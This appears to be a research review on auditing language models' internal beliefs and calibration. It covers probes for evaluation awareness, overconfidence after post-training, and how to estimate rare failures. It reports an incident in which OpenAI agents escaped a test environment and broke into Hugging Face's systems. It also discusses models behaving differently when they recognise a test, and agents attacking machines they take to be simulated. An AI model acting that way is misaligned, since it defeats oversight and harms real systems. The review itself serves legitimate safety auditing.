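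A second process had 36 possible posteriors, many of which led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct posteriors (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions like those in the table, which matter only for later predictions. In this case, the researchers could recover the posterior only by combining the activations of all layers, and they did not test whether the network used the posterior.

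*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that a transformer's updates depart from the exact Bayesian rule in predictable ways, because attention handles earlier tokens in parallel while the rule takes them one at a time. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that the activations of 45 trained networks pointed almost exactly in the directions the theory predicted, even in contexts held out of training.

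Real text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A new network, trained only on this text, partly tracked the hidden direction. Its activations predicted the correct posterior with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But a network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from having learned how the directions follow each other.

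In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly invented. Linear maps from the activations recovered the correct posteriors with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the posterior in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those the new posterior implied. This is good evidence for the "use" condition, at least for next-token prediction.

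The activations also contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a program that uses only the last three to five letters, but for most processes its activations contained enough information to predict more accurately. An auditor who studied only the outputs would have underestimated how much the model had inferred. However, Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the models predict well, and the predictions stabilized only after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

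These experiments are the clearest cases of a checkable belief inside a model, but they can't show whether the belief is too strong or too weak. Suppose a network's internal probabilities moved only half as far from one third as they should. The linear map would double the movement and fit perfectly, because it is fitted to the correct posterior rather than the model's own. When an agent looks at an unfamiliar server, there is no known posterior to fit the map to.

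### Evaluation or deployment

The studies closest to the real-or-simulated question look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can make test results a poor guide to behaviour in use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations within the pairs gave a direction at each layer, and they scored each prompt by the position of its activations along that direction.

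The researchers tested the probe on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They repeated the test with ten different samples. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random evaluation prompt higher than a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer of every model, the AUROC was above 0.7, and random directions did not explain the result. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it was below 0.5, so the same method ranked deployment prompts above evaluation prompts more often than not.

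The probe scores were barely related to the models' responses. Heidari and colleagues collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated how much awareness of a test each response showed. At least 93.9% of every model's responses got the lowest rating, zero. The correlation between probe score and rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, which was about what random directions produced. This is limited evidence that the models believed something their responses didn't show, because hardly any ratings differed from zero and all the prompts came from one benchmark.

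Pushing activations towards the evaluation side made models talk about tests more, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. But the push might only steer a model towards the topic of testing, without changing what it believes about its own situation.

The researchers probed Olmo at each stage of its training to see when the distinction appeared. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning on examples sharpened the separation, and the direction barely changed afterwards. This suggests that the distinction comes from the pretraining text and that post-training makes it clearer.

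It remains uncertain what the probe distinguishes, because benchmark prompts and user messages differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make it unlikely that the probe tracks such features. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a less careful probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on benchmark questions and user messages. That probe labelled 94.5% of user messages as evaluation once a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format, but it labelled none of the conversational test prompts as evaluation.

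Training on both formats in both groups cut the first error to 7.2% and eliminated the second. But every deployment prompt in that experiment came from the ShareGPT collection, either original or rewritten, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT messages. The test prompts it had to identify were opening lines of dialogue that give a reader little reason to suspect a test.

### From a score to a probability

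Even a probe that separated evaluation from deployment perfectly wouldn't reveal the probability a model assigns to either one, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one agent assigns "real" a probability of 1% on every evaluation prompt and 2% on every deployment prompt, and another assigns 1% and 99%. A probe that read either agent's belief exactly would have an AUROC of 1. But with the attack threshold of 25% from the first section, the first agent would attack every real machine and the second would attack none.

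A probe like the one described at the start of this section produces a number between 0 and 1, but its base rate comes from the auditor's training set, so the auditor in effect supplies the prior. Suppose an auditor trains the probe on equal numbers of real and simulated machines, and it gives a new machine an 80% probability of being real, or odds of 4 to 1. If the auditor retrains it with one real machine for every 99 simulated ones, the constant b falls by about log 99, and the odds for the same activations become 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. The agent hasn't changed, so neither figure can be read as its belief.

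To put the score on the agent's own scale, an auditor would have to connect it to the agent's decisions. The auditor could train the probe on probabilities inferred from choices, like Smolin and Wilder's, instead of on true labels. Alternatively, the auditor could move the activations along the direction in small steps and record the stakes at which the agent stops attacking. Neither Heidari and colleagues nor Devbunova tried this, and either approach would still leave the problem of separating beliefs from values.

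### Access to the model's internals

Probing requires the model's activations, which text answers and token probabilities don't provide. Anyone can record them from a model with public weights. For a closed model, the developer has to run the probe, give the auditor access to the model, or build an interface that returns activations. Testing the "use" condition also requires permission to change activations during a run. Finding out which stage of training produced a belief requires earlier versions of the model.

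An auditor may not need activations from every layer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four models with public weights. They started with the text of the answers, then added word probabilities and hidden layers, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Of the hidden layers, only that first one made a crucial difference. More access didn't always help with kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. A developer might therefore share one layer's activations without sharing the weights. But one layer could be too little for recovering a posterior, since the 36-posterior process of Shai and colleagues required all the layers together.

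Outside investigators have sometimes had far less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, but they couldn't query the main model involved.

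## Calibration on questions with known answers

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still ask it thousands of questions with known answers and check how often it is right when it is confident. The results depend a good deal on what the auditor counts as confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers usually put a number on its confidence in one of these ways:

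- Token probability: they read off the probability that the model gave to the token "B", which might be 72%.
- Agreement: they ask the same question 20 times, and if the model answers B 14 times, its confidence is 70%.
- Verbalized confidence: they ask the model how sure it is, and it might say 90%.

Token probabilities are harder to use with longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of ten tokens at 90% each has a probability of about 35%. Researchers often correct for length, in this case by taking the tenth root, which gives 90%. Neither number is quite the chance that the answer is right, because the model could have worded the same answer in other ways.

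Agreement across repeated answers reflects a model's belief only if the model gives each answer in proportion to how likely it thinks that answer is. Jang and colleagues found that post-trained models often don't do this. A model that is 70% sure of B could answer B 20 times out of 20.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that the confidence a model should verbalize depends on whether the researcher asks before or after it reasons. Before it reasons, the model should give its chance of solving the problem, which might be 60%. Afterwards, it should give the chance that this particular answer is correct, which should be higher after a sound attempt and lower after a muddled one.

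Once every answer has a confidence level, the calibration curve works the same way for all three. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, such as 50% to 60%, and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The choice of groups can change the result. Suppose a model is right on 62% of the answers it gives at 52% confidence, and on 48% of an equal number at 58%. If all these answers are in one group, confidence and accuracy both average 55% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but separating the two confidence levels raises the ECE to 0.10.

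### Before and after post-training

Pretraining encourages base models to be calibrated, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If a base model gives "B" a 70% probability on each of many exam questions like those in the training text, B should be the printed answer to about 70% of them. Post-training usually doesn't optimize for this match.

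Early results were consistent with this. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models carry useful information about which questions they can answer correctly, and that base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same loss in six newer models with public weights. It measured confidence from token probabilities on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions from 57 subjects.

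| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat version | ECE, base | ECE, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After post-training and with the chat format, every model was more accurate but less calibrated. Gemma 3 4B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, the same as a model that is certain of every answer and gets 58% right. When the post-trained models were run without the chat format, their ECE was on average 0.13 higher than before post-training. The chat format added another 0.03.

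Asking the models for a percentage did not help. The researchers showed each model all four options and asked how likely each was to be correct. The ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52 for the base models and between 0.41 and 0.71 for the chat versions. A model that gave 95% to every option would score 0.70, since only one option in four is right, so the worst of these models came close to rating every option as correct. Earlier work had found that stated percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. Asking about wrong options is a harsher test, which may explain part of the difference.

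The best commercial models did much better on one small test. *ConfidenceBench* put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required calculation, and others were about facts that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always giving a probability of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

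The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which makes the human comparison less favorable to the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and could have scored 0.208 by doing the same. Compared with those scores, the volunteer's actual probabilities cut the score by half, while Gemini's cut it by only 28%. One person is weak evidence, but this volunteer seems to have been better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt.

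On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models were underconfident. They tended to say 25% even though they guessed right far more often than that. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain. Good calibration on such questions may not extend to harder ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures, but settled 10% of them.

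### Rewards for sounding sure

Several things probably make post-trained models overconfident. One is that language models learn to sound sure from reward models that favour confident responses. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour such responses whether or not they are correct.

RLHF can miscalibrate token probabilities even when tone plays no part. In the earlier example of a hedge and a confident answer, RLHF multiplied the odds of the answer that raters preferred by 7.4. If it does the same to an answer that a base model correctly gives a 70% probability, the probability rises to 95%, but such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

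Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself improve calibration, because the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way on maths problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Its AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.58 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

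### No credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that guessing therefore always scores better than abstaining. On 1,000 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns about 100 points and produces about 900 wrong answers, while abstaining earns no points.

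A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 1-point penalty for errors makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

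The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess and add that it was only 10% sure without losing points, but it wouldn't gain any either, so a developer who trains for high benchmark scores does not reward the model for adding this.

### Trust in its own answers

The third cause is who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer, either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", which the researchers converted to numbers.

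For stated percentages, the effect was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. An auditor can easily reduce the overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's, since this requires no retraining.

The extra trust might be reasonable in ordinary use, because a model's reply is usually the answer it considers most probable, whereas a user may propose anything. But in this experiment the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, so the attribution carried no information about which was correct. If the models had learned that answers in the assistant's position tend to be right, they were applying an expectation from normal conversations to a situation where it was false. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a habit of agreeing with themselves would produce the same results.

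Some evidence suggests that a related bias is small in a recent frontier model. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and told it in some cases that another instance of Claude had produced them. It was more lenient in those cases, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. Because this test concerns conduct, it can't show that the bias in judging the correctness of answers has gone.

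### What the model knows and what it reports

A model that states too much confidence may still have better information about whether its answer is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' activations that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The researchers used the first signal to set how far to steer the second, which made the models' stated confidence considerably more accurate.

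This suggests that much of the error arises when the model puts its confidence into words. But a probe's base rate comes from its training labels, so the internal signal can look well calibrated even if the model has no calibrated estimate of its own.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Let z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. A method by Damani and colleagues gives the reward z − (c − z)², which is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

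p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty maximises the expected score in this way. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns 0.24. The p² term also means that more accurate answers earn more. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

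The formula gives the best policy, but training may not reach it. Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that, before this kind of training, three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The models gave most of their answers, right or wrong, one of a few high confidence values.

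Such bunching is hard to undo, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for a given confidence value is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states the value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose the correct confidence is 30%, but the model says 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other one. With the Brier penalty as the reward, the push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model said each number half the time, the push would be 25 times as strong.

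Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward and compared the model's results on two maths benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned to lower its confidence in general without learning much about which problems were difficult.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 100%, if the response is correct, or 0%, if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 responses is still 60%. The researchers sample equally from all target values, so the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. It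 learns the reasoning only from correct responses.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Brier reward | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then Brier reward | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

All the training questions were about maths. On other subjects, the ECE fell slightly more than on maths, but it started much higher and ended at 0.18, which is still a large error. The AUROC improved much less on those subjects than on maths.

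Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. They scored the first confidence against the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second against whether the answer it gave was correct. On maths problems, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.21 to 0.03 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.14 to 0.02 for one with 30 billion. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.03, but it was 0.14 when the researchers swapped the two targets, so it matters which target each confidence is scored against.

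The confidence stated before reasoning bunched here too, collapsing to a handful of values early in training and never recovering. The researchers fixed this by training that estimate alone for the first few hundred steps (100 for the larger model). One method they compared achieved an ECE of 0.02 with the larger model but an AUROC of only 0.51, apparently because the model had learned to state about the same confidence for every problem.

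The largest remaining errors were on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The 30-billion-parameter model answered only about 5% of them correctly. Its ECE fell from 0.89 to 0.40, which implies that its average stated confidence fell from about 92% to about 45%. Neither group tested a frontier model, so these results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work on the systems most people use.

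### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each report gives results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration score. The GPT-4 report included one, but reports for later releases did not.

Two system cards from September 2026 show what developers measure instead of calibration when they test factual accuracy. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 questions from 41 topics without web access and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The model's net score, right minus wrong, was 0.57. It abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This scoring is better than the kind that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a wrong answer loses a point, so guessing raises the expected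 score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. But the results don't include probabilities stated by the model, so nobody can draw a calibration curve from them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It compares models on how often they make any error and how often they repeat the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Again, these error rates give users little help in judging when to doubt the model.

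Developers could publish calibration scores with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a score requires only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and that most benchmarks already provide both. The field has no reporting standard that requires a score. They propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in method. In its card, Anthropic names two sets of legal rules that it follows, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it describes its compliance in terms of assessing and managing systemic risks.

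### Facts and situations

In nearly all these tests, the model estimates how likely an answer about a fact is to be correct. These estimates still reveal one part of the effective prior, which is how often the model expects to succeed at a given kind of question. For example, a model trained on maths problems, most of which it could solve, reported about 45% confidence on SimpleQA trivia questions that it nearly always got wrong. The developers' choice of training problems probably helped set that expectation, although they only meant to teach the model to be honest about its answers.

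A good score on MMLU is hardly evidence about whether an agent expects a machine to be real or simulated. Anthropic's card comes closer by reporting how often models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less often than Mythos 5. But an auditor would also need to know how often that conclusion is right, which this measure doesn't show.

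Adding a question about the situation to an existing benchmark would not supply that figure, because every item in a benchmark is a test. A model that always answered "this is a test" with 100% confidence would get a perfect Brier score of zero, but it would be wrong every time it worked for a real user. To measure this kind of calibration, an auditor needs both real and simulated cases and has to know which is which.

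## Measuring miscalibration in new and high-stakes situations

With a labelled set of real and simulated machines, an auditor could measure how often an agent mistakes one for the other. The result would apply to machines like those in the set, but the mistakes that matter most tend to happen elsewhere, in situations that are rare or new to the agent.

### Why a good score does not carry over

A test set usually mixes several kinds of case. Among the answers that an agent gives with confidence c, let s_k be the share that concern cases of kind k, and let a_k be the agent's accuracy on them. Its overall accuracy at that confidence is

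Σ s_k a_k,

and the agent is calibrated if this equals c at every level of confidence. The accuracies depend on the agent, but the shares depend on whoever put the test set together.

The agent in the first section's table was usually wrong about unfamiliar targets, but these made up only 2% of the total, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was still zero. If half of its targets had been unfamiliar, the same agent would have been right 53% of the time, with an ECE of 0.42.

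A pooled score can also rest almost entirely on one kind of case. For *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 played panels of experts and predicted success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Their Brier scores were about 0.13. Statisticians split such a score into

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is. The reliability term was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical gap of 8 percentage points. That's a good result, but 95% of the task results came from a single benchmark. The other two benchmarks supplied 50 of the 73 predicted rates but only 5% of the task results, so the models could have done much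 worse on them without changing the total much.

A score also applies to only one version of a model. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions and tracked its ECE on held-out questions. ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%, which for small p means any rate above about 3/n.

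After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, and an agent with that failure rate would still fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million tasks daily.

Independent trials are hard to get. If the 300 trials are 30 repeats of each of 10 scenarios, and the scenario determines whether the agent fails, the auditor effectively has 10 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 26%.

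Calibration scores barely change when an agent misjudges the probability of a rare event. Suppose 1% of machines are real rather than simulated, and an agent puts the figure at 0.1%. Its Brier score will be worse than a calibrated agent's by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. But if attacking a simulated machine earns 1 point and attacking a real one loses 200, the agent should attack only when the probability that a machine is real is below about 0.5%. Because its estimate is below that threshold, this agent attacks every time and loses about 1 point per machine on average.

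### Calibration under distribution shift

Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing a model's log scores for the possible answers by a number called the temperature. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Developers choose the temperature that fits best on questions with known answers, then apply it to other questions.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested whether the correction still works on questions unlike those used to fit it. They measured the ECE of four small post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions, with a temperature fitted either on similar questions or on a general set of questions and answers. They also tested their own training method, which rewards less concentrated predictions as long as the model still fits its training answers.

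| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general set | New method, trained on general set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

For Llama and Vicuna, applying the temperature from the general set gave worse calibration than no correction. The new method transferred better and improved calibration for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied between training runs. For free-form trivia, Jin and colleagues trained on one set and tested on another. Their method lowered the average error only from 0.085 to 0.067, while a rival training method raised it to 0.111.

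Training a model to state honest confidence has had similarly mixed results. Finlay and colleagues also tested their two maths-trained models on three other sets of questions.

| Questions | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 30B model | ECE, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78% | 0.03 | 82% | 0.02 |
| GPQA (science) | 38% | 0.09 | 58% | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.08 | 57% | 0.11 |
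| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.40 |

The training reduced the calibration error on every set. The large errors that remained on SimpleQA fit the earlier suggestion that the models had learned in maths to expect success. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model was about equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA but had four times the calibration error on TriviaQA. An auditor who had tested that model only on maths and GPQA would have concluded that its calibration carried over almost perfectly.

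Auditors who use a separate tool to estimate a model's confidence still face miscalibration in new situations. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes and assessor models improved calibration on questions like those they were trained on, but that the gains often disappeared on code and factual questions.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

A question about the future is always new in one respect, because no training text can contain the answer. In ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models give probabilities for events whose outcomes are still unknown. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that this removes the risk that a model has already seen the answers. Tests on past events are quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcomes can leak into them.

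AI systems have become very good at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A year later Grok 4.20 had a better score, 0.102, but was still 0.017 behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

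Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

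How well such a score measures a model's own prior depends on what information the model was given. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after a correction for multiple comparisons. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) avoids this by giving models only the question, so that their answers reflect what they learned in training. It also compares their scores with those that base rates alone would give, because interpreting a Brier score requires a baseline.

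Forecasts are also subject to distribution shift. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question. Nobody knows whether a central bank will raise interest rates next spring, but the question resembles hundreds that have been settled. A good record on such questions is limited evidence of how well a model will forecast when it is working on an unfamiliar server.

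An agent's questions also tend to be conditional, such as whether anyone will lose data if it deletes a file. If the agent leaves the file alone, nobody learns whether deleting it would have caused data loss. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The next task, according to Alexander, is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions, of which conditional forecasts are listed first.

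Tournaments are also too small to test very low probabilities. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. If a bot had correctly given every event a 1% chance, we would expect about three to happen, with a 5% chance that none would.

### Checking consistency without an answer key

An auditor can detect some errors without knowing any outcomes. In the earlier betting example, a model's probabilities for an outcome and its only alternative added up to 110%, so their combined error had to be at least 10 percentage points. The martingale property gives a similar check on how beliefs change over time.

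These checks can reveal errors in a model's probabilities, but passing them doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because coherent beliefs can still be false. Training a model to pass could hide errors from an auditor without correcting them, because the model might just learn to subtract its first answer from 100%.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses consistency to correct a model's confidence without needing to know which answers are right. The model answers each question twice, and the method records whether the answers agree. If second answers agree with only 70% of the first answers that had a token probability of about 95%, the method lowers the confidence of such answers to 70%.

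Across 36 combinations of models and tasks, this correction lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.20 to 0.07. A version trained on correct answers lowered it to 0.05. But when Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of maths problems and applied it to another, it raised the error from 0.10 to 0.14. A more elaborate version, which learns from the model's activations, did better, with an error of 0.095.

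The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns agreement, and it lapses when the questions change. Let C be the corrected confidence, S the chance that a second answer agrees with the first, and Z a variable that is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

Collecting more pairs of answers shrinks the first term on the right but not the last term, which is large when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. An agent that always mistook a certain kind of real server for a simulation would give the same answer every time, so the method would raise its confidence in that answer to nearly 100%.

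### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give this example and suggest sampling risky cases more heavily, then correcting for the imbalance. If W_k is the share of real use that falls into category k, and r_k is the failure rate there, the overall rate is

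Σ W_k r_k.

Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve another company's server. The agent fails at one in 1,000 of those and never fails elsewhere, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would probably contain no failures. If all 10,000 tasks involved another company's server, the auditor would expect to see about ten failures, and could multiply the resulting rate by 1% to estimate the overall failure rate.

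But the auditor has to know where the risk is. If the agent also failed at one in 50,000 ordinary tasks, its true failure rate would be three times the estimate, and the skewed sample would not reveal it.

An auditor can also extrapolate from near misses, much as engineers estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels. Suppose the auditor can read from the token probabilities how likely an agent is to attack without checking. Of 10,000 test prompts, 1,000 make this at least 0.001% likely, 100 make it at least 0.01% likely and 10 make it at least 0.1% likely. Each tenfold increase in the probability makes such prompts ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will make such an attack at least 10% likely, and a million prompts in real use will include about ten of these.

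This would be a useful warning from a test in which nothing went wrong, but only if the rare failures have the same causes as the near misses. For example, an agent that goes wrong only when someone has accidentally connected a practice network to the internet may produce no near misses on a properly isolated network.

### High-stakes tests that look like tests

More trials help only if the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. Dangerous situations are hard to stage convincingly, partly because they are rare in ordinary work. An agent that has an easy chance to sabotage a research project has some reason to suspect someone arranged it.

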